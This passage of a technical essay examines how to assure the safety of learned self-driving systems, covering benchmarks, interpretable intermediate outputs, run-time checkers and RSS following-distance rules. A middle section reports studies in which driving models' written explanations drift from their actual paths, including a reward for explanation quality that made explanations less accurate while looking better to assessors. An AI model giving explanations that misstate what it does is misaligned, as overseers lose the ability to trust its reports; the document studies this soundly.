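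Near-independence is also hard to establish. The taxi's camera and lidar channels each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their budget allows *c* to be at most 4. If 1% of each channel's failures have a shared cause, *c* is about 100. If the channels' failures had the correlation of 0.60 that Gottschalk and colleagues found between image-recognition networks, *c* would be about 6,000. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that dangerous vehicles are easier to detect because they are close, and that rare types of vehicle are more likely to be at the roadside than straight ahead, but an overturned lorry is also rare and may well be lying across the lane.

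The last term of the formula covers failures in which every part works, such as Ullrich and colleagues' example of a car going too fast outside a school. This term is only assumed to be small. To show that it is below ε, the team has to test the whole car on about 1/ε examples, as it would with a single network. The formulas also don't show that the parts took fewer examples to train, because they only bound the failure probability of a system that already exists.

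Later theory is clearer about what intermediate steps contribute to training. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) study a learner that must work out an unknown rule, which a language model applies *T* times in a row to reach an answer. If the learner sees every step, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on *T*. If it sees only the final answer, the number can grow with *T* at almost any rate up to linear. Hiding ten steps might therefore require about ten times as many examples. In both cases the number still grows at least as fast as 1/ε, so seeing the steps isn't enough by itself to rule out rare failures with few examples, and the 2016 saving comes instead from near-independence.

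These results are only a rough guide to driving, which isn't one rule applied repeatedly, and they don't all favour visible steps. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) points out that for some simple models, learning from final answers is computationally hard even when learning the individual steps is easy. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs the opposite case, in which the individual steps take many examples to learn but the final answer is always the same, so learning it takes no examples.

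Pretraining has changed the comparison more than any theorem has. The 2016 argument is about a network that learns only from pairs of sensor inputs and commands, but many driving networks now start from a pretrained image encoder. In *ReDrive* (2026), a pretrained encoder with a new planner scored 86.7 out of 100 on the NAVSIM benchmark. Training the encoder and planner together raised the score to 90.4. When the researchers froze the improved encoder and trained another planner from scratch, the score was 90.2. A new planner could therefore get most of the benefit of joint training from the frozen encoder.

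Large fleets also make the 1/ε data requirement easier to meet. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, says that Tesla's cars can produce about 500 years of driving data a day, or 4.4 million hours. Supporting the taxi's limit of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour would take about 300 million failure-free hours, which such a fleet accumulates in ten weeks. But people do much of that driving, and recordings of them don't show what the network would have done. Pretraining and fleet data therefore help much more with training an end-to-end system than with validating it.

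### Lost information, cascading errors and upkeep

Tesla's main complaint about modules is the interface between perception and planning. Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, called it ill-defined and "very lossy" in an earlier talk (Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*), because engineers find it hard to pass uncertainty through the whole system. In one of his examples, a car can avoid a large puddle only by using the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on whether anything is coming and how far the car can see. In another, a car waits for some chickens to cross the road. Their leg movements show that they mean to cross, but he doubts that anyone would want to build a detector for chicken legs.

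The examples are stronger evidence against hand-written rules than against modules. UniAD's modules exchange learned lists of numbers which, unlike a fixed list of boxes and labels, could in principle carry information about a puddle or a chicken's legs.

Narrowing the connection between perception and planning can improve driving. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* When their planner received a bird's-eye view of the scene in 10,000 pieces, the car completed 36% of its simulated routes without an infraction. When they cut off the far left and right of the view and compressed the rest into 375 pieces, it completed 57%. At 240 pieces, it completed 41%. The wide connection seems to have let the planner pick up false clues, since it often attended to distant or hidden places that had nothing to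 do with the manoeuvre. The compressed interface was still learned, so the result doesn't show that a list of bounding boxes would work as well.

Errors pass from one module to the next because each module normally treats its input as correct. If a car needs four modules to be right, and each is right in 99% of scenes independently of the others, all four are right in about 96%. Joint training can reduce the effect of these errors by teaching the planner to leave more room where the detector is often wrong. But the planner then depends on that detector's error pattern, so replacing the detector with a more accurate one might make the car drive worse.

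Small models also take a lot of work to maintain. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the industry's early collections of specialised models as "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Kapse adds that different situations often need different connections between modules, so the number of connections grows. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, engineers working on rule-based systems may spend years adding rules for rare situations that people handle intuitively.

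### The companies' own reasons

Tesla's other reasons include timing and scale. A single network takes a predictable time to produce each command, while a program with many branches takes longer in some scenes than in others. Elluswamy expects more data and computing power to achieve more than hand-engineering. He considers evaluation the hardest problem with this approach. Another is that the network must reduce roughly two billion pieces of input to two commands, steering and acceleration, and can easily learn to base those commands on spurious correlations.

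In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, explains that the company emphasises generalisation because it wants to supply many manufacturers and can't afford a separate network for each. He says Wayve's cars first drove in Tokyo only four months before the company showed the system to the press there. Kendall thinks hybrids of rules and learning often "get the worst of both worlds". He also accepts that more data alone won't make the system safe, and that its architecture has to allow for a safety case.

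Waymo gives some of the same reasons for using fewer, larger models. It wants models to learn from data what matters in a scene, rather than rely on "brittle human priors", and it expects large models to keep improving with more data and computing power. But Waymo rejects a single network from pixels to steering because people can't easily understand how such a network produces its output.

Mobileye still favours separate parts, which it calls "compound AI". Its post *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry?* (2026) concedes that end-to-end systems can drive in an adaptable, human-like way. But it objects that these systems' decisions are hard to interpret, validate or modify, which complicates approval in different countries. It also says that separate parts let a car maker tune the driving style to suit its brand. The post doesn't repeat the 2016 claim by Mobileye's researchers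 about exponentially more examples.

All four companies describe products they sell, and none gives figures for the same car with and without modules. Tesla and Wayve say more about flexibility and scale, while Waymo and Mobileye say more about checking the result, so the two pairs may want different things from an architecture.

### Why a good score on recorded drives can mislead

Testing planners on recorded drives takes fewer resources than any other way of comparing them. In this open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and proposes a path, and the evaluator measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The car never follows the proposed path, so if the planner steers 20 centimetres too far left, the next image still shows the road from the human driver's position and the error can't grow. Other drivers in the recording don't react to the planner's choices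 either. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car carries out each plan, and the planner's next input reflects the result.

A planner can also score well on recorded drives without any data about the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a small network that matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, using only the car's own speed and acceleration. Most cars' motion changes little over a few seconds, so a prediction based on current motion is usually close.

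Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results for seven systems that had both an average error on recordings and a closed-loop driving score. The driving scores came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. UniAD had one of the smallest errors, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score, 65.9, with an error of 0.92 metres. The rank correlation between error and driving score was −0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few systems.

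NAVSIM predicts better. It still replays recorded traffic, but it checks a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route:

score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5 *TTC* + 2 *C* + 5 *EP*) ÷ 12

*NC* stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, *DAC* for staying on the drivable area, *TTC* for time to collision, *C* for comfort and *EP* for progress. Because *NC* and *DAC* multiply the rest of the score, a serious failure in either can reduce it to zero. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between this score and the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90.

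The components of the NAVSIM score are less reassuring for a safety engineer, because progress correlated with the Bench2Drive driving score at 0.83 and collision avoidance at only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision record of the eight systems on NAVSIM but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the scoring rules they used for these systems count slow driving separately, so the cause is unclear. The systems also differed in sensors, networks and training data.

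### Comparisons that change only the planner

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, kept UniAD's trained perception fixed, removed only its planner, and tested sixteen combinations of textbook methods in its place. Each combination took UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines as input and sent the same controller the same kind of path as the original planner. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that produces realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds cars to them.

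Nine of the sixteen combinations scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and six of those gains were larger than two standard errors. The best combination, which searched for a path around obstacles and then optimised the car's motion along it, raised the average score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the textbook planner 13 times. There was no gain when other cars steered straight at the test vehicle, because UniAD didn't forecast the turn and so the planner's input didn't include the movement it had to avoid.

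Keeping the perception fixed also helped Look find where some failures began. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenarios. In 31 of those, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the fault lay with the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look couldn't tell which part was responsible. This test wouldn't work on a monolithic network, which has no separate planner to replace.

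The experiment covers one end-to-end system, designed in 2023. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than every textbook planner. HUGSIM's score also doesn't account for the direction of traffic, so a planner loses no points for swerving into the oncoming lane.

On nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark that gives planners the true positions of objects and a detailed map, the ranking depends on how the other cars behave. The usual traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for keeping a distance from the car in front. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the most relevant of these cars with ones whose behaviour a network had learned from recorded traffic, and retested the planners. On the harder set of scenarios, the average scores were:

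| Planner | Method | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with learned adjustments | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the human driver | None | 68.8 | 85.9 |

In the learned traffic, Diffusion-Planner avoided major failures, such as severe collisions or leaving the road, in 84% of scenarios, compared with 81% for PDM-Closed. The human driver's low score in the rule-based traffic suggests it was unrealistic. But each planner did best among cars that resembled it. PDM-Closed builds its proposals from the Intelligent Driver Model, while the learned traffic and Diffusion-Planner use the same family of networks. According to Look, other researchers had also picked the harder scenarios because PDM-Closed did badly on them. On a random set of scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed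 ahead in both kinds of traffic, although its lead shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2.

Holtz and colleagues' experiment on Bench2Drive also changed little besides the interface. Narrowing it raised the driving score from 66.9 to 82.6, a gain well beyond the roughly 5 points by which the same system's score can vary between runs. The error on recordings fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres, so an open-loop test would have shown almost none of the improvement.

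Rule-based planners still compete with learned ones when they have good information about the scene, but the best learned systems have overtaken them in some tests. None of these experiments compares a monolithic network with a modular system that has the same sensors, training data and computing power, so the results don't show that confinement generally makes a car drive worse.

### What the benchmarks leave open

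Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 metres long, and each contains one dangerous situation. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) warns that the routes don't test long-term planning, and that systems may have trained in the same simulated towns. *CLEAR* (2026) describes another CARLA benchmark, longest6 v2, with 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each containing 5 to 21 dangerous situations. Even on Bench2Drive's short routes, Holtz and colleagues' final system completed only 72.7% without an infraction.

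Driving scores also give severe failures too little weight for a safety assessment. On Bench2Drive, hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.5. Under the older CARLA scoring rules, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.7, so two of them multiply it by 0.49, a slightly larger reduction than for hitting a pedestrian. A planner could therefore raise its average score by driving faster, even if it hit a few more pedestrians.

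The number of tests is also far too small to support the taxi's limit of one failure in 10 million encounters. Completing all 220 Bench2Drive routes without a collision would show only that a system's collision probability on such routes was below about 1.4%. The bound would be about 0.7% for HUGSIM's 436 scenarios and 0.3% for the 1,118 in nuPlan's standard validation set. These calculations assume that the scenarios are independent, but many of HUGSIM's are variations on the same recorded drive.

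Companies have driven enough miles to provide more evidence about rare failures, but they haven't published a matched trial of the two architectures. Waymo uses cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo told Axios that it found, when training its models, that its cars could see far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them removed. If Waymo's cars crash less often than Tesla's, the reason could be the extra sensors, the maps or the choice of roads rather than the architecture.

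## Keeping checkable intermediate outputs in a jointly trained system

UniAD and Waymo's robotaxis combine joint training with outputs that a person can check, including a list of nearby objects. But the planner also receives learned vectors, such as UniAD's queries, so it may base a decision on something missing from the object list or fail to act on a listed object.

### What passes between the modules

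Hu and colleagues explain that UniAD's tracking module outputs a human-readable 3D box for each tracked vehicle and sends a matching vector to the motion module. Another vector represents the car itself and passes from tracking through motion forecasting to the planner, which uses it to produce waypoints. Only the last step, in which a conventional optimiser moves the waypoints away from occupied patches, uses a readable output directly.

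The Waymo Foundation Model, which Waymo described in December 2025, has three parts. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, their attributes and learned vectors. It has to be fast enough for the car to react when someone steps out from behind a parked car. The driving vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, this model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even though the lane is physically clear. The world decoder uses both sets of outputs to predict what other road users will do, draw a detailed map and generate trajectories, which a separate layer then checks.

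Waymo's system outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in readable form. Waymo uses these outputs to check the driving, run simulations efficiently and score the results. The system's parts communicate mainly through learned vectors, and training signals pass back through all the parts. Understanding AI says each object probably has its own vector, as in an earlier Waymo research system. A pedestrian's vector might then encode the position of her head, arms and legs, which few engineers would think to include in a list of attributes.

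Waymo had earlier built EMMA, a research model based on Gemini that turned camera images into objects, road layout and a trajectory. EMMA produced its object list alongside the trajectory, so a correct list showed only that the model could find objects, not that it based the trajectory on them. EMMA was also expensive to run and poor at spatial reasoning. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that such a monolithic design is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

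In the newer design, engineers who know what is in a scene can test the sensor fusion encoder's list by itself. Waymo's post gives no measurement of how much the world decoder relies on that list.

### A pedestrian on the list and no braking

Suppose the taxi's team adopts a design like Waymo's. The taxi is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead. The encoder lists her immediately, with a position that is off by 30 centimetres. The decoder plans to continue at the same speed, and the taxi reaches her in just under three seconds.

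The recording is enough to check two requirements. Detection met its limits of 50 metres and 50 centimetres, but the car failed the braking requirement, which was to command full braking at least 14 metres before reaching her.

The requirement between these two, that planning must brake in time for anyone the earlier modules flag, is the difficult one to test. In the classical taxi, the planner received only the list, so engineers could test it on millions of artificial lists with people at every distance and speed. A jointly trained planner also needs vectors, and nobody can write by hand the vector for a pedestrian 40 metres away. The team has to produce it by running the encoder on real or simulated sensor data, which means testing the encoder and planner together. The team can find examples where the planner fails, but it can't establish the planner's failure rate from lists alone.

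The effect on the fault tree is easiest to see by splitting the probability of failure:

P(no braking) = P(missed) × P(no braking | missed) + P(listed) × P(no braking | listed)

In the classical taxi, the car never brakes for a pedestrian it misses, so the first conditional probability is 1. The second is the combined failure rate of prediction and planning, which engineers can study separately. In the joint system, neither is known in advance. The car may brake for a pedestrian missing from the list, because the vectors contain enough information about her, or it may fail to brake for one who is listed. If only 4 × 10⁻⁸ of pedestrians are missing from the list but the decoder fails to brake for one listed pedestrian in 100,000, the car's failure rate is about 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times the limit, and a better detector wouldn't help.

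In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) found failures of this kind in simulation. They turned 14 recorded drives into scenes from which they could render new camera images, and added a car that UniAD would hit in about four seconds if it didn't react. They ran each scenario 100 times. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that used UniAD's own detections. The rule braked if an object was less than two seconds ahead and within two metres to either side, and otherwise kept the car's speed constant.

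| Planner using UniAD's perception | Collisions with a stationary car | With an oncoming car | With a crossing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own plan | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| The same plan after the optimiser | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| The braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

UniAD detected the stationary car in 97% of cases at 5 to 15 metres and 98% at 15 to 25 metres. The difference between the network's and the rule's collision rates shows that, in at least 78% of the stationary runs, the network hit a car that the rule avoided using the same perception. The rule collided in 100% of the head-on runs because braking alone can't prevent those collisions.

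The images were rendered, but UniAD's detection score was almost the same on real and rendered versions of the original drives (0.490 and 0.489). The scenes had no pedestrians because the renderer couldn't show bodies that change shape, so the result can't be used to estimate how often UniAD would fail to brake for a person. It still shows that good detection and a dangerous plan can occur together very often.

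Training a planner to agree with its own perception didn't reliably prevent collisions. VAD's training penalises plans that conflict with its detections and predictions, but its own plans still hit the stationary car in 96.2% of runs. UniAD's optimiser helped much more, though it adjusted each waypoint separately and sometimes steered the car into the obstacle.

### Testing whether the plan depends on the output

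A tester can check whether the plan depends on an intermediate output by changing that output and seeing whether the plan changes. In UniAD, deleting a box from the displayed list might have no effect, because the matching vector still goes to the motion module, so the tester has to change the vector instead.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did this with SparseDrive, another end-to-end planner. In 81 recorded frames, they blanked one detected object's vector at a time, reran the planner and measured how far the path moved relative to the original. They judged an object relevant if it could physically affect the car, given its position, speed and type. A vehicle ahead in the same lane would be relevant, for example, but one parked well off to the side would not. Removing a relevant object changed the path by 4.6% on average, about 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one.

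SparseDrive's plans generally depend on the right objects, but the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 4.8% on average, slightly more than a typical relevant object did. Guo and colleagues interpret this as occasional severe reliance on irrelevant objects. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it sets the largest effect among about 40 irrelevant objects in a frame against the average effect of a relevant one. The sample of relevant objects was also small, with only 64 in one part of the analysis.

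The test itself doesn't affect driving. When Guo and colleagues removed the suspicious objects from the planner's input, the average error on recorded drives rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate rose from zero to 0.08%. They haven't tried the method in closed-loop driving. The method also relies on SparseDrive's own detections, so it can't test the effect of a pedestrian SparseDrive never detected.

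For the taxi, the team could blank the pedestrian's vector in scenes where the car brakes correctly. If the car still brakes, it may be responding to something else, such as a crossing or the car's own falling speed. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) disturbed VAD's images and its data on the car's own motion separately, and concluded that the motion data largely determined the model's plans.

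Another test gives the planner only the readable outputs, without the learned vectors. Look tested its textbook planners this way. The best scored higher than UniAD's planner, but the worst scored 5.8 points lower, so the readable outputs were enough for good driving only with a suitable planner.

The best textbook planner also left the route in turns more often than UniAD's did, because the predicted road outline often omitted the branch it had to take. UniAD's planner may have found information about that branch in the vectors. *Look* changed both the information and the planning method, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A cleaner test would train the same learned planner once with the vectors and once without.

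The strictest option is to have the encoder pass the planner only named quantities, such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, moving left at 1.5 metres a second". PlanT, a research planner mentioned in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, works from object-level representations to make its plans easier to explain. Limiting the planner to named quantities restores the classical interface, so engineers can test the planner on artificial lists of objects. However, the planner then receives no information about anything the designers forgot to name, such as the puddle in Elluswamy's example.

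Holtz and colleagues improved driving by narrowing the channel, but an assessor still couldn't read the learned values it carried, because compression alone doesn't make the vectors interpretable.

Even named quantities can change their meaning during joint training. If the planner brakes too late, training can reduce the error by making the encoder underestimate the distance to pedestrians. The car would then drive better even though its distance estimates had become less accurate. To prevent this, the team has to keep penalising distance errors during joint training and check the estimates again afterwards.

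### Whether a written reason matches the driving

Vision-language-action models have a different kind of readable output, because they produce both text and a driving path from camera images. Nvidia's Alpamayo first generates a short explanation, which Nvidia calls a chain of causation, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck". A second module then produces the path.

The second module has the same bypass as UniAD's planner. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the module reads the first model's stored internal activity for the images, the car's recent motion and the prompt, as well as for the explanation. It could therefore produce a sensible path from the images and make little use of the explanation.

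Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) measures how often the two agree. A program converts the path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compares them with the action in the text. The score is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. The paper gives averages for a small version with 0.5 billion parameters, after different kinds of training:

| Training | Quality of the explanation (0–5) | Agreement with the path | Close encounters | Average path error |
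|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of labelled examples | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% | 2.19 m |
| With a reward for agreement too | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% | 1.92 m |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% | 1.94 m |

Rewarding only the quality of the explanations raised the scores they got from the grading model but made them less accurate about what the car would do. An assessor who judged the system by reading its explanations would have thought it had improved. The reward for agreement corrected much of this inaccuracy and also reduced the path error.

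Agreement between the text and the path still doesn't show that the text influenced the path, because a model could choose the path from the images and write a matching reason. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the explanations of four models and generating the path again from the same images. They subtracted the effect of harmless rewording and compared the remaining change in the path with the change when the cameras went blank. They also counted how often the path ended on the side stated in the original text.

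| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of changing the stated decision | Stated side matches the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, second dataset | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | None | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Almost none | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text matched its path about 92% of the time across both datasets, but changing the decision in the text had less effect than deleting it. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to a changed decision, yet its original text predicted the side no better than chance. A team therefore has to measure how often the text matches the path separately from how much the text affects the path.

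The low figures for Alpamayo may be partly due to the method. If a car nudges left around a truck on a road that bends right, its path can end on the right even though the text was correct. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart at the median, so many of them were probably turns, which are easier to classify. Nvidia's agreement score also covers speed and includes scenes with no sideways movement. Alpamayo's chance-level result is far too weak to support a safety requirement, though it doesn't prove that half of the model's explanations are false.

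Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that had appeared as reasons in the models' explanations. Those objects no longer appeared in the new explanations, which is encouraging, but the paths didn't always match the new decisions. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left while the path stayed about the same.

Training a model to generate reasons may improve its driving even if the text has little effect on what the car does. On difficult recorded scenes, a version of Alpamayo trained with explanations had an error of 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for one trained only on paths. In simulation, the version trained with explanations left the road in 11% of scenarios and the other in 17%. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found less benefit with other models. Removing the written reasoning changed their planning scores only slightly, while removing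 data on the car's motion and route lowered them a lot.

### How much of the hierarchy returns

The object list partly restores the boundary between the encoder and the decoder. After a crash, the team can check whether the pedestrian was on the list. If she was, the team can concentrate on how the decoder used the encoder's outputs, which is an advantage over a monolithic network. But the decoder also receives the vectors, so although the team can still fill in the FMEA table with what the list contained after each detection failure, it can no longer assume what the car will do as a result.

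The taxi's team can write specifications for the readable outputs. It can keep its limits on detection, test them separately for children and in fog, and set an acceptable error rate. It can't write a similar requirement for a vector whose numbers have no agreed meaning. A written explanation is easier to read than a vector but still hard to specify, because the team first has to decide which facts would make a reason correct.

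Keeping intermediate outputs restores very little independence. The object list and the plan depend on the same encoder, so low sun and spray can remove a pedestrian from both, and comparing them would then reveal no conflict. Waymo's driving vision-language model might still detect the pedestrian, but it also relies on the cameras, and it feeds the same decoder as the encoder does. The team therefore can't multiply the failure rates of the encoder and the vision-language model as if either could stop the car by itself.

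Ullrich and colleagues point out that fixed interfaces let engineers replace one part without assuring the whole system again, provided the replacement meets the part's specification. Engineers lose this advantage when they retrain the parts jointly, even if the object list keeps the same format, because the vectors can change.

Freezing the encoder would preserve the evidence about its detections, and the *ReDrive* experiment suggests that the system may lose little by it. When Nvidia trains Alpamayo's path module, it similarly blocks the training signal from altering the language model. The team would still have to test how each new planner used the frozen encoder's vectors.

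The tests need to cover the version that runs in the car. Waymo's largest models are too big for its vehicles, so it trains smaller ones to imitate them. Nvidia plans to reduce its 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super to about 2 billion parameters for cars, according to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, 2026), a Japanese report on an industry conference. A smaller model could produce the same object list and explanations as the original but rely on them to a different degree, so the team would need to repeat the influence tests on the smaller model.

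## Adding an independent checker to a learned driver

The taxi's team can read a jointly trained network's list of pedestrians, but the list doesn't show that the car will brake for them. Another approach is to put a separate checker between the network and the controls. The network proposes a trajectory, the checker tests it, and a simpler fallback takes over if the trajectory fails. The team can then focus its safety analysis on the checker and the fallback, which engineers can specify in advance.

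### How a checker decides

Suppose the taxi's checker runs ten times a second. Each time, the learned driver proposes a trajectory, which is a path and a speed for the next few seconds. The checker has an estimate of the taxi's motion, the road and anything in the way. It first applies physical limits, such as rejecting a turn too sharp for the tyres at that speed. Then it checks that the trajectory keeps the required distances from other road users and obeys traffic rules such as speed limits and red lights. If the trajectory passes every test, the taxi follows it. Otherwise the fallback takes control and, in the simplest design, brakes in the lane.

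The checker has to intervene before the car is in danger. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A checker can avoid such situations by calculating what would happen if the car followed the learned driver's proposal until the next check and the fallback then took over. If the car would still stop safely, the checker can accept the proposal without assessing its quality.

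At 50 km/h the taxi needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop, and it covers 1.4 metres between checks. Suppose the learned driver keeps proposing to continue at that speed towards a pedestrian. When she is 16 metres away, the checker accepts the proposal, because the taxi will still have 14.6 metres left at the next check. At 14.6 metres it rejects the same proposal and brakes, because accepting it again would leave only 13.2 metres. A real checker would need a margin for delays and measurement errors.

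### From aircraft to cars

The idea comes from control engineering. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His Simplex architecture switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler one that engineers can verify thoroughly, to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second. The Boeing 777 was an existing example, with a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the older 747's.

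Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, the general name for mechanisms that check a controller while it operates and override it if necessary. The controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

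Auto GCAS's designers ranked doing no harm first among its requirements, avoiding interference with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

NASA later extended this work to small drones, with several monitors watching for different dangers. The US Federal Aviation Administration took an interest, and according to NASA, this led the standards body ASTM to publish a standard in October 2017. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) is the revised edition. It covers any "complex function" that engineers haven't developed to the usual aerospace standards, including machine learning, and surrounds it with four parts:

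- The input manager validates incoming data and checks that they are consistent.
- The safety monitor decides whether the complex function is misbehaving or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state.
- The switch passes on one source of commands at a time.
- The recovery function returns the aircraft to a safe state or keeps it in one.

These four parts must meet the level of rigour that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. Under the standard, the arrangement covers a situation only if the monitor can recognise the danger and a recovery function can deal with it.

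Industrial robots have long had a simpler kind of independent checker. A laser scanner or light curtain monitors the space around a robot arm. If someone enters it, a separate safety controller stops the arm and checks that it stays still, whatever the robot's main program commands. Engineers calculate how far the boundary of this space must be from the danger. If people approach at 1.6 metres a second and the system takes half a second to detect them and stop the arm, the boundary has to be at least 0.8 metres away, plus a margin.

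The robot's checker has an easy task because it monitors a fixed area, can treat a trolley like a person, and mostly just loses production time when it stops the robot unnecessarily. Standing still is also safe for an arm bolted to the floor, but it may not be for a humanoid robot such as Agility's Digit, which could fall over if its motors lost power. Digit is the first robot to use Nvidia's safety system for robots, according to 智东西's Chinese report *英伟达发布首个全栈物理AI安全系统，Agility率先上车* (2026). The system can use external cameras and AI agents to extend a robot's perception and control its behaviour as conditions change. That makes it more flexible than a light curtain, but a safety engineer then has to assess another learned system.

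### A rule for following distance

A checker for cars needs rules precise enough to program. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from Mobileye, proposed the best-known set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. These rules apply to a car's behaviour regardless of how its software works, so a checker can enforce them on a learned driver.

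The rule for not hitting the car in front starts from the worst reasonable case. The front car brakes hard. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes less hard than the front car did. The rear car needs a gap of at least

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² ÷ (2*b*) − *v*₂² ÷ (2*B*)

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the least braking it will then apply, and *B* is the greatest braking the front car will apply. If the answer is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the distance the front car covers while stopping.

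Suppose the taxi follows another car, both at 14 metres a second (about 50 km/h). Let the response time be one second, *a* 2 m/s², *b* 7 m/s² and *B* 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then

14 + 1 + 18.3 − 12.3 = 21 metres

If the gap falls below this, RSS requires the taxi to make a "proper response". For up to one second it may do anything except accelerate faster than 2 m/s². After that it must brake at 7 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. The proof is by induction from each safe moment to the next.

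The rule also takes little computation, because the checker can work out the highest acceleration each nearby car permits and apply the lowest of these limits. It doesn't have to consider every combination of what the other cars might do.

For a stationary obstacle, the last term disappears and the minimum distance rises to 33 metres. This is more than the 28-metre stopping distance calculated earlier because RSS allows for the taxi accelerating during the response time. Pedestrians can step into the road from the side, so handling them requires further rules about right of way and visibility.

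RSS has a separate formula for oncoming traffic, which adds the stopping distances of both cars. If each drives at 14 metres a second and can brake at 7 m/s², they need about 67 metres between them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) works through separate formal proofs for following and oncoming cars. The guarantee for oncoming cars holds only if both drivers brake. If the other driver doesn't, the taxi may do everything RSS requires and still crash head-on.

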